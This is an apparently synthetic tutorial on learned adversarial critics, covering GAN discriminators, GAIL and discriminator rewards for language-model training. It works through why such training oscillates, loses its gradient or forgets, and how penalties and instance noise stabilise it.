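# The reliability of learned adversarial critics for training and evaluating AI systems

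## What is a learned adversarial critic, and what is it used for?

A learned adversarial critic is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs (images, text or actions) of another model, the generator, while the two train against each other. The critic learns to tell those outputs from reference outputs (photographs, human writing, the answers of a stronger model) or to find faults in them, and the generator learns to get a better score. Most adversarial critics are discriminators, which are classifiers with two labels, "reference" and "generated".

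Developers use a learned critic when they have many good examples but no rule for scoring them. For example, they can collect a hundred thousand photographs but can't write a program that measures how natural a photograph looks. A critic trained on the photographs can score new images, and a training algorithm can use that score. Researchers first used the method for image generators in 2014 and for simulated robots in 2016, and they have recently returned to it for language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters against a discriminator that compared their answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. *TAD* (2026) applies a similar reward to models that control robots. It also cites the use of adversarial losses in video generation and in faster sampling from diffusion models, which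 make images by removing noise in steps.

### The original game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the founding design, the generative adversarial network or GAN. Its generator G is a neural network that turns random noise into an image. Its discriminator D is a second network that takes an image x and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data. The paper compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Write p for the distribution of the reference data, q for the distribution of the generator's outputs, and E_p and E_q for averages over each. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

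min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

The first term rises when D gives reference images high scores, and the second rises when D gives generated images low scores. Updates to D push V up, and updates to G push it down. Training alternates between one or more steps on D, using a batch of each kind of image, and one step on G. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step on D each time, because running D to its optimum before each step on G would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. Early in training, D rejects the generator's crude images with near-certainty, and log(1 − D) is almost flat there. In practice, they therefore had G maximise log D, which has the same fixed point and a much steeper slope there.

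*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats GAN training as a game because each network's loss depends on the other network's weights, which its own updates cannot change. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of networks in which neither can lower its loss by changing alone, rather than the minimum sought in ordinary training. The pair may circle this equilibrium without ever settling on it. Progress is also harder to judge than in ordinary training, where a falling loss is a good sign, because a falling generator loss may mean a better generator or a worse discriminator.

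### What the score measures

Hold the generator still and let the discriminator train until it can improve no further. Each output x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and a discriminator with no limits on its capacity can set D(x) separately for every x. Setting the derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), to zero gives the best score:

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose a reference source has only two possible outputs, A in 80% of cases and B in 20%, and a generator has the proportions reversed. For A, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so D* = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. For B, the score is 0.2. Expressed as odds, the score is a density ratio, D*/(1 − D*) = p/q, which is how often the reference source produces an output relative to how often the current generator does. For A, this ratio is 4 to 1.

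This ratio does not measure quality. If the generator learns to produce A half of the time, the ideal score for A drops to 0.62. The score is 0.5 when A makes up 80% of the generator's outputs and 0.46 at 95%, although neither A nor the reference source has changed. Once the generator matches the source exactly, A and B both score 0.5, even though the source produces A four times as often. A rare blunder can outscore everything else. If the source produces it once in a hundred tries and the generator once in a thousand, it scores 0.91. An answer better than anything in the reference data has p near zero, so the ideal discriminator scores it near zero as well.

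A generator trained to match a reference should still produce an output more often when the ratio is above 1 and less often when it is below 1. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with an ideal discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. In the example, V starts at −1.00 and falls to −1.39, which is −log 4, when the generator matches the source. An ideal critic's loss would therefore reliably measure progress towards the reference. Actual critics do not meet the conditions of the proof. Manisha and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, point out that nobody can train the discriminator to convergence at every step, that the theory gives no estimate of how large the networks must be, and that loss curves from real runs do not indicate convergence.

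### From gradients to rewards

An image generator can learn from how its critic's score changes with its weights, as well as from the score itself. Pixel values vary smoothly with the generator's weights, so backpropagation can carry the slope of the score through every pixel to those weights. This does not work for text, because a language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. A tiny change in the weights shifts the probabilities, but the draw still yields one token or another, so backpropagation cannot carry a slope through it. Actions add another obstacle because their consequences depend on an environment whose workings the training algorithm usually does not know.

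Reinforcement learning can train the generator without passing a gradient through the output or the critic. It uses the critic's score as the reward, and researchers then call the generator a policy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a policy-gradient method samples outputs from the policy and, for each one, multiplies a number for how good the output was by the direction in weight space that makes the output more likely. This gives the generator less information to learn from, because it gets one number for a whole output, while the image generator got a slope for every pixel.

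*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applies the same idea to imitation learning, where a policy must copy an expert from recorded demonstrations and has no reward to learn from. In this method, called GAIL, the discriminator receives pairs of a situation and the action taken in it, and learns to tell the policy's pairs from the expert's. The discriminator's output D is high for the policy's pairs, the reverse of the GAN convention, so the policy minimises log D. Each round of training collects new behaviour from the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then updates the policy by a limited amount to guard against noisy gradients.

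Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while plain supervised copying of the demonstrations never exceeded 60% of expert performance. Supervised copying did better with little data on one simpler task, Reacher. GAIL also needed a lot of simulator interaction, about as much as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a "local cost function", which is apt because, by the formula above, its scores depend on the current policy's behaviour.

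For language models, Ye and colleagues had the discriminator score whole answers. It starts as a copy of the student model, the smaller model under training, with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Its loss compares two answers to the same prompt:

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

Here σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the loss falls as the teacher's answer outscores the generator's by a wider margin. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the best possible score under this loss is log(p/q) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For outputs A and B above, the ideal gap between the two scores is log 16, or about 2.77. So the density ratio still determines the ideal score when the outputs are text, and it still depends on the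 current generator. Ma and colleagues describe the reward as a moving target because every policy update changes q.

### GRPO and RLVR

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that uses rewards to update a model's weights. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of outputs (64 in that paper). Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model.

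If a critic gives four answers the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 12, 11, 10 and 9 would produce the same advantages, so a critic can shift its whole scale from one update to the next without affecting the policy. Ma and colleagues observe that only the order and relative spacing of scores within a group matter. But scores of 0.502, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 also produce practically the same advantages, so differences that may be only noise can affect the policy as much as large differences do.

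Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a verifier, a program that, for example, compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or checks that a text obeys an explicit constraint. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term and used a reward of 10 for a correct output and 0 for any other. Its runs used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, so neither RLVR nor GRPO requires the other. Later work often combines them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, defines RLVR with a verifier that returns 1 or 0 and uses GRPO to standardise the rewards within each group of answers. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and give no information about which answer to prefer.

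### Three components that resemble an adversarial critic

In reinforcement learning, "critic" usually means the value estimator, which does a different job from an adversarial critic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes a reward model, which scores a whole answer, from a value function, which estimates how much reward remains from a given point. PPO uses the value estimate as a baseline to reduce noise in the updates, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, note that even a bad baseline leaves the policy gradient unbiased. Errors in an adversarial critic can bias the gradient, because the critic's score is the reward itself.

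The same paper explains why a generator and discriminator are adversaries, while a policy and its value estimator normally are not. The generator is like a policy in an environment that randomly shows either the policy's image or a real one, and pays a reward of 1 whenever the image is real. The policy can't influence which image appears, so it can't raise the true reward. But a critic that learns only from examples will still learn to associate certain features with reward. When the policy adds those features to its images, the reward doesn't increase, so the critic lowers the value it assigns to them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that follows a good value estimate does earn more reward, so the two models' objectives complement each other.

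A frozen reward model resembles an adversarial critic and may have the same architecture. Developers usually fit it to human preferences, then hold its weights fixed while the policy trains, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. A co-trained adversarial critic needs only reference outputs, not human comparisons, and it keeps learning from the policy's current outputs. Freezing the reward model keeps its scoring scale fixed, but the policy may learn to exploit its errors. The *DeepSeekMath* team also tried an intermediate approach, retraining its reward model on the policy's newer outputs with 10% of older data mixed in.

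A verifier involves no learning, and it cannot detect anything its rule does not cover. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to repair faulty Python programs using a verifier's result, a discriminator's score, or the product of the two. With the verifier alone, the model learned to pass the tests by rewriting the code from scratch. With the discriminator alone, it learned to make small edits like those of human programmers but did not repair more of the programs, so correctness was harder to learn from examples than resemblance to human repairs.

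### Two jobs and three requirements

An adversarial critic can serve as a training signal or as an evaluator. For training, it must rank the generator's current outputs usefully. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets a similar condition for black-box on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from feedback on its own answers and the teacher supplies only text. The feedback must apply to what the student currently produces. An evaluator must score outputs from different systems and different points in training on one scale. Scores that are good enough for GRPO can be useless for this, because a constant added to every score in a group cancels within that group but not between different versions of the critic. The experiments above did not use the critic for evaluation. Ho and Ermon measured their policies by each simulator's true cost function, which was not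 used to train the discriminator, and Ye and colleagues relied on human raters and on scores from another OpenAI model, GPT-4o.

How well a critic can do either job depends on three properties. *Stability* means that the same output keeps roughly the same score as training goes on. In the worked example, output A's score fell from 0.8 to 0.5 even with a perfect discriminator. Some instability therefore comes from the objective, and engineering cannot remove it from a critic that tracks the current generator. Real critics also add noise, and they can lose the ability to recognise outputs they used to detect.

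*Validity* means that a higher score goes with more of what the developer wants. If the aim is to resemble the reference, the density ratio is valid by construction, provided that the critic computes it from features that matter. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained on raw text may rely on any statistical difference, including shortcut features such as verbosity, word choice and formatting. To exclude these, they passed the discriminator only selected features of each output, such as a summary of a story's plot. If the aim is correctness, validity has to be tested, and the discriminator in the repair experiment was not valid enough to make programs work.

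*Comparability* means that scores from different times, or from critics trained alongside different systems, are on the same scale. It is the hardest of the three properties for a co-trained critic to achieve, because an average score of 0.5 can mean either that the generator matches its reference perfectly or that the discriminator has learned nothing. A frozen critic's scores are comparable because one fixed function produces them all, but they can lose validity as the policy starts to produce outputs that the critic's training data didn't cover. GRPO can work without comparability, but it needs validity within each group and enough stability that one update does not undo the last.

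## Why do adversarial losses oscillate or go flat?

An adversarial loss can oscillate throughout training, or it can go flat because the critic no longer gives the generator a gradient to follow. Both failures can occur without noisy data or programming errors, and both appear in examples with one or two weights that can be worked through by hand. A generator can also keep cycling through the same outputs because the critic forgets how to detect ones it used to recognise.

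### A game with two numbers

In a simple two-player game, one player controls x and tries to minimize f(x, y) = xy, while the other controls y and tries to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives this game from a very small GAN. The generator multiplies its noise by one weight, the discriminator multiplies its input by another, and the loss contains the product of the two weights.

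The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, their new positions are:

x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

Square both lines and add them. The cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

So every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, this factor is 1.01 per step and 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 over 100 steps, so the distance grows by about 64%. The players spiral outwards even though each always moves in the direction that improves its own result.

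Smaller steps only slow this down. With η = 0.1, a lap around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from it by 37%. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the general result that simultaneous steps diverge at any constant step size in bilinear games, in which the payoff is a product of the two players' weights. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. With infinitely small steps, the players would travel around a circle centred on the equilibrium. A finite step follows the tangent instead, so it ends slightly outside the circle.

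GAN training usually alternates, with one network reacting to the other's latest update. Here that means replacing x with x_new in the second line. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, a special case of a conservation law that Bailey and colleagues proved for bilinear games. The players therefore stay on a fixed ellipse around the equilibrium and never converge to it. With η = 0.1, the ellipse is nearly a circle, its longest radius about 5% greater than its shortest, and the players go round it about every 63 steps.

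The average position approaches equilibrium because opposite sides of the ellipse cancel. Gidel and colleagues showed that the average's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t alternating steps, whereas the average of simultaneous steps diverges. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies the same rate for games with many weights per player. This convergence helps little if someone stops training and keeps the latest generator, which may be at any point on the ellipse.

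### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built the same circling into a GAN with the original logarithmic loss. Every reference example in their Dirac-GAN is the number 0. The generator has one weight, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one weight, ψ, and gives an input x the score ψx. As in GAIL, a high score means "generated", so the generator tries to lower its score. The loss is

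L(θ, ψ) = f(θψ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The generator takes steps down this loss and the discriminator takes steps up it:

θ_new = θ − η f′(θψ) ψ

ψ_new = ψ + η f′(θψ) θ

Here f′, the slope of f, lies between 0 and 1 and equals ½ at zero. These are the equations of the xy game with η multiplied by the same factor, f′, in both lines. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² therefore stays constant wherever the pair starts.

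Eigenvalues describe this behaviour near the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0, and they also work for networks with millions of weights. First, write down how the velocity of each weight responds to a small displacement of either one. In the Dirac-GAN, θ has velocity −½ψ and ψ has velocity ½θ, which gives the matrix

[ 0, −½ ; ½, 0 ]

Its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, or ±½i. A displacement with eigenvalue a + bi rotates at speed b while its size scales as e^(at), so it shrinks if a is negative and grows if a is positive. In the Dirac-GAN, a is zero and b is ½, so the pair rotates without getting closer to the equilibrium.

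The motion resembles a pendulum's. Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator, ψ = 0. The discriminator learns that generated numbers are larger, so ψ rises and pushes θ down towards 0. When θ reaches 0, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest because it has been rising the whole time, and it pushes the generator past the target to negative numbers. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the process repeats from the other side. Even a generator that starts on target, at θ = 0, moves away if ψ is not 0. The generated and reference examples are identical at that point, so training does not change the discriminator's slope, and that slope pushes the generator away.

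The loss is a poor guide to where the pair is on this circle. When the radius is 1, L ranges from about −1.67 to −1.17 and passes through its equilibrium value of −1.39 four times per lap. The generator is exactly on target at two of those crossings and at its farthest from the target at the other two.

With steps of finite size, the Dirac-GAN behaves like the xy game. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps always move the pair away from equilibrium, and their simulations of alternating steps settled into stable cycles. Extra discriminator steps between generator steps do not pull the pair back towards equilibrium, and neither did separate learning rates for the two networks. The exception is a generator that maximises log D, as Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in practice. The pair then converges in the idealised case of infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly.

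### When the standard GAN settles

In *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved that, under certain conditions, a standard GAN that starts close enough to equilibrium returns to it exponentially fast, even though neither network trains to its optimum between updates. They also showed that the Wasserstein GAN can cycle forever instead of converging. Its critic has no logarithms in its loss and is trained to widen the gap between its average scores for reference and generated outputs, subject to a limit on how steeply its scores may change.

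The difference comes from damping, which pulls the critic back towards giving everything the same score. For a critic with one weight, the damping term in Nagarajan and Kolter's matrix is 2f″(0)K, where f″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero and K is the squared sensitivity of the critic's score to its weight, averaged over the reference data. The standard loss has f″(0) = −¼, but the Wasserstein loss is a straight line, so its f″(0) is zero and it has no damping. The generator's entry in the matrix is zero for both losses, because a critic that gives everything the same score rates all generators equally.

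In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, the reference data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies noise with that same spread by a weight a, and the critic's score is wx². Equilibrium is at a = 1 and w = 0. The average of x⁴ over the data is 1/5, so the damping term for the standard loss is −0.1, and the eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.33i. The weights a and w still rotate around equilibrium, but their distance from it shrinks by about 61% with each rotation. With the Wasserstein loss, the eigenvalues are about ±0.67i, so the weights circle equilibrium indefinitely. Nagarajan and Kolter's plots of this system show the same two patterns.

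The Dirac-GAN has no damping, even though it uses the curved loss, because all its reference examples are at 0. The score ψx is 0 there for any value of the critic's weight ψ. Since changing the weight doesn't change the score on the reference data, K is zero and the curvature of the loss has no effect.

Nagarajan and Kolter's fourth assumption excludes this case. It requires every generator close to the equilibrium to have the same support as the reference data, where a distribution's support is the set of outputs it can produce. When the supports match, a change in the critic that doesn't affect any reference score doesn't affect any generated score either, so it cannot move the generator. In the Dirac-GAN, the reference support is the single point 0, and the support of a neighbouring generator is the single point θ. The critic can tilt without changing its score for the reference data,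 but the tilt still moves the generator. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. In the wx² example, a small change in a widens or narrows the generator's range, so the supports differ, but the pair still settles. Nagarajan and Kolter give a weaker version, which allows different supports if the critic also scores zero on the outputs of slightly displaced generators, but they acknowledge that it still rules out some simple systems.

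Mescheder and colleagues argue that training real image generators is closer to the Dirac-GAN. Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, so a critic's score can slope at right angles to that sheet without changing for any real image. Even if the sheet has some thickness, the damping may be very weak. In the wx² example, simultaneous steps converge for any step size below 0.9, but with a hundredth of the damping, the limit drops to 0.009.

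### What a local result leaves open

A proof of local stability covers some region around an equilibrium, but as Nagarajan and Kolter explicitly note, it does not establish how large that region is or whether a run that starts from random weights will ever enter it. They also assume that a suitable equilibrium exists, and their proof does not rule out bad equilibria elsewhere. Under one version of their assumptions, the generator can fail to match the data even at the equilibrium, as long as the critic cannot distinguish the two.

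A generator could therefore settle at an undesirable local equilibrium. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) hypothesizes that these equilibria cause mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of output found in the reference data. Its main evidence is that critics often have very steep slopes near some real examples when a generator collapses.

Adversarial training can be stable but inaccurate. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) models the reference data and the generator's outputs as isolated points, each with a fixed share of the probability, and trains only the positions of the generated points. In this model, generated points can settle stably on a reference point even when their combined share is smaller than that point's share. The generator then under-produces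 that output, and nothing in the local dynamics corrects it. Stability also depends on a penalty λ on the size of the critic. If the critic's step size is below 2/λ, any generator step size below λσ² is guaranteed to be safe, where σ measures how smooth the critic is. The range of generator step sizes guaranteed to be safe therefore shrinks to zero as λ does.

These theorems also assume exact gradients that flow from the critic through the output to the generator. A policy trained with GRPO instead receives a noisy gradient estimate based on standardised scores, and none of the results above covers that case. The rotation in the xy game is a good reason to expect cycling when a language model and its critic train together, but only experiments can show whether it happens and how severe it is.

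### A critic that separates too well

In the circling examples, the critic's gradient moves the generator in the wrong direction, but a critic can also stop providing a gradient at all. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) note that, in practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. This is puzzling because, in theory, a developer should train the discriminator as close to its optimum as possible before each generator update, so that the loss accurately measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

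Their explanation again depends on supports. Suppose an image generator turns 100 random numbers into an image with 12,288 pixel values. Its outputs lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions within the 12,288-dimensional space of images, and real images lie on another low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a sizeable area, just as two sheets of paper crossing in a room meet only along a line. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that some discriminator can then separate the two sets perfectly, scoring real images 1 and generated ones 0. Its score is also constant around almost every point of both surfaces, so small changes to almost any generated image leave the score at 0, and the score doesn't indicate which change would be an improvement.

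The ideal loss also becomes uninformative when the two distributions never overlap. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close together they are, so V, the value of the original GAN game, is −log 4 + 2 log 2 = 0. For example, if the reference is always 0 and the generator always outputs θ, an unrestricted ideal critic gives V = 0 at both θ = 10 and θ = 0.001. V drops to −1.39 only when θ is exactly 0. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that an ideal critic's loss measures the distance to the reference still holds, but here that distance is the same for every θ except 0.

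A real discriminator is never perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the generator's gradient for a nearly perfect one. If the discriminator's scores and slopes are within ε of the perfect ones, the gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M is a limit on how strongly the generator's outputs respond to changes in its weights. When ε is small, this bound is roughly Mε, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches perfection.

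They checked this on a DCGAN, a convolutional image GAN. After training it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-pass generator, whose samples they call remarkably good. In what they call the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. A developer who keeps the discriminator weak to avoid this gets inaccurate gradients instead.

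Goodfellow and colleagues' remedy, having the generator maximise log D, avoids the vanishing gradient but can produce a very noisy one. The slope of log D is the slope of D divided by D. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both numbers are close to zero, so small errors can change their ratio greatly. If the slope is 0.002, the ratio is 2 when D = 0.001 and 20 when D = 0.0001. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the resulting gradient has infinite variance if the errors in D and in its slope are independent random noise. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the new discriminator improved, except against the generator that had already converged, and using them made the samples noticeably worse.

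They also showed that when the discriminator is ideal and the distributions do overlap, this alternative loss penalises unrealistic outputs heavily and omissions very lightly. A generator can therefore do well by producing a few kinds of convincing image and ignoring the rest.

### Equal scores in GRPO

A policy trained by reinforcement learning never uses the critic's slope, so a flat critic is harmful not for its flatness but when it gives every answer in a group the same score. Suppose a discriminator recognises all four of a language model's answers to a prompt as generated and scores each of them 0. Every advantage is then 0, as it is when a verifier marks all the answers wrong. (The standard deviation of the scores is also 0, so implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy is then updated only by GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model,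 which pulls it back towards that model.

The advantages are zero whether all four scores are 0.9 or all four are 0.5. Zero advantages may therefore mean that the critic detects everything, that the policy fools it every time, or that the critic has learned nothing.

GRPO also loses its signal more abruptly than an image GAN, where the generator's gradient fades gradually as the discriminator approaches perfection. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so the policy's updates keep their size until the scores are tied or nearly tied. That division also magnifies any noise in the small differences that remain, much as dividing by a tiny D does in the log D loss.

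A language model gives every possible string some probability, so its support formally overlaps with that of any reference, and the theorem about perfect discriminators does not apply directly. A critic can still separate two sets of long answers almost perfectly if it finds one reliable cue. Whether the student's answers then receive tied scores depends on the form of the score. Ye and colleagues' discriminator returns an unbounded number, so it could give the teacher's answer +10 and the student's answers 0, −1, −2 and −3, detecting every student answer while still ranking them. But with a gap of 10 or more, the loss for each comparison is less than 0.00005, so further training would barely refine the scores. The loss also only compares a student's answer with a teacher's, so it does not directly train the discriminator to order the student's answers correctly, and that order is all that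 GRPO uses.

### Forgetting

A co-trained critic usually receives only the generator's current outputs. Neural networks that learn tasks one after another tend to lose the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) and *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) treat each new version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator. The generator's updates make forgetting worse than in ordinary sequential learning, because they move its outputs to wherever the current discriminator performs badly.

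Suppose reference answers are always 200 words long and a generator writes answers of either 300 or 100 words. The critic judges only length and gives higher scores to answers it rates as more like the reference. While the generator writes 300 words, the critic only has to learn that shorter is better. That rule scores a 100-word answer above the reference, so the generator switches to 100 words. The critic then learns that longer is better, and the generator switches back to 300.

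| Generated answers in the critic's latest training data | Score for 100 words | Score for 200 words | Score for 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 100 words | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row needs a critic that can score the middle highest, which a straight-line rule cannot do. But capacity alone is not enough. Thanh-Tung and Tran studied a version of the Dirac-GAN whose discriminator has a hidden layer and can form such a peak. They proved that the best discriminator against only the current output still slopes in one direction throughout, so it gives high scores to old outputs on the far side of the target. When they added one old output to the discriminator's training data, its scores peaked at the target by the tenth iteration, and the generator's swings shrank to small fluctuations.

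Perfect optimisation would not prevent a critic from forgetting mistakes the generator has abandoned, because the objective permits it. The ideal score for an output is p/(p + q), where p is how often the reference produces it and q is how often the *current* generator does. Once the generator abandons a bad output, q is zero. If the reference never produces it either, the formula gives 0/0, and any score is equally acceptable. If the reference produces it even once in a million tries, the ideal score is 1. A critic that still rejects abandoned mistakes does so because it retains something from earlier training or because its rule happens to generalise, and the loss doesn't preserve either.

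In a test with reference data in eight clusters around a circle, Thanh-Tung and Tran found that the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified the generator's outputs from iteration 3,000 as real. The generator kept moving from cluster to cluster. This forgetting and mode collapse reinforced each other, because a discriminator can reject one tight group of outputs with a crude rule without learning what the distant reference clusters look like. On real images, the severity of forgetting depended on the network and the dataset. A convolutional discriminator worked reasonably well on faces, but on CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs, it could not tell real images from noisy ones, and training did not converge.

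Liang and colleagues measured forgetting more directly. They saved 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals while a GAN trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then reset the discriminator and trained it to convergence on each saved set in turn. After each new set, its ability to recognise the previous one dropped sharply. The experiment shows that a GAN discriminator can forget the generator's earlier outputs. It does not measure how fast this happens in ordinary training, where the discriminator gets far fewer updates between changes in the generator.

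To test whether a discriminator that forgets less produces a better generator, they penalised changes to the discriminator weights that had mattered most for recognising earlier outputs. On the eight-cluster problem, the average score for quality and diversity rose from 2.8 to 7.7 over ten runs, close to the 7.9 that the true data would receive. But a penalty on large weights, which preserves nothing specific about earlier outputs, raised the score to 6.0. Much of the gain may therefore come from restraining the discriminator, and the rest from remembering old outputs better.

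Developers can check for forgetting during a run by keeping a fixed set of old outputs and scoring them repeatedly. When Thanh-Tung and Tran did this with generated digits between iterations 10,000 and 200,000, the standard discriminator's scores for the same images varied seemingly at random. With a gradient penalty, the scores stayed below 0.5, the threshold for classifying an image as real.

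## What makes the original two-network game settle?

The Dirac-GAN circles because nothing pulls its critic's weight, ψ, back to zero. Researchers have devised several remedies for image generators. Some supply that pull, while others limit how steep the critic can become or change how the two networks are updated. Most come with a proof, but the proofs cover much less than a full training run.

### Penalising the critic's slope

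A zero-centred gradient penalty charges the critic for any slope in its score:

R = (γ/2) × the average of |∇D(x)|²

Here ∇D(x) is the slope of the score with respect to the input, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Mescheder and colleagues call the penalty R1 when the average runs over reference data and R2 when it runs over generated outputs. In the Dirac-GAN, the score ψx has slope ψ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both equal γψ²/2. This adds −γψ to the critic's velocity. Near equilibrium, θ then has velocity −aψ and ψ has velocity aθ − γψ, where a is the strength of the coupling between the networks (½ for the standard loss). The matrix becomes

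[ 0, −a ; a, −γ ]

Its eigenvalues solve λ² + γλ + a² = 0, which gives

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − a²)

With a = ½ and γ = 0.6, the square root is √(0.09 − 0.25) = 0.4i, so the eigenvalues are −0.3 ± 0.4i. The pair still rotates, but its distance from equilibrium shrinks by 99% with each rotation. With γ = 1, the square root is zero, both eigenvalues are −0.5, and the rotation disappears. A larger penalty slows convergence. At γ = 2, the eigenvalues are −1.87 and −0.13, and the pair eventually approaches equilibrium almost four times more slowly than at γ = 1, because the critic is so flat that it barely moves the generator. Too small a penalty requires small steps, because while the pair still rotates, simultaneous updates converge only if the step size is below γ/a², which is 2.4 for γ = 0.6 but 0.04 for γ = 0.01.

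Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 or R2 makes more general GANs converge too, if they start close enough to equilibrium and take small enough steps. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the reference distribution exactly and that the critic can detect any small departure from it. The generator and the reference data need not have the same support, so the proof covers data that lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible images. In their image experiments, generators trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of picture. R1 kept training stable on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

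### Instance noise and the Wasserstein GAN

Instance noise is Gaussian noise that the developer adds to every reference and generated example before the critic scores it. Its inventors wanted the two distributions to overlap, but it also damps the game. In the Dirac-GAN, the reference examples no longer all sit at 0, so a change in ψ now changes their scores, and Nagarajan and Kolter's damping term, 2f″(0)K, is no longer zero. For noise with standard deviation σ, K is σ², and Mescheder and colleagues derived the eigenvalues

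λ = f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − a²)

For the standard loss, with f″(0) = −¼ and instance noise of σ = 1, the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.43i, the same as with a gradient penalty of γ = 0.5. The rotation stops at σ² = 2, which corresponds to γ = 1. This agreement is expected, because the zero-centred penalty began as an approximation to instance noise.

The Wasserstein GAN has no such damping, because its loss has no curvature. Its limit on the critic's slope, originally imposed by clipping the critic's weights, has no effect near the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium, because the critic there is almost flat and well inside the limit. The updates are therefore the same as in the xy game. The critic's optimal slope also jumps from one extreme to the other as θ crosses zero, and a few gradient steps are not enough to make that change.

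WGAN-GP, the usual penalty for Wasserstein GANs, works against convergence in this example. It penalizes the critic when its slope differs from a target g, typically 1, so it pushes the slope away from zero just when the generator is right. Close to equilibrium, each update with step size η moves ψ by about ηγg. With η = 0.1 and γ = g = 1, ψ moves by about 0.1 at every step, however close the pair is to equilibrium.

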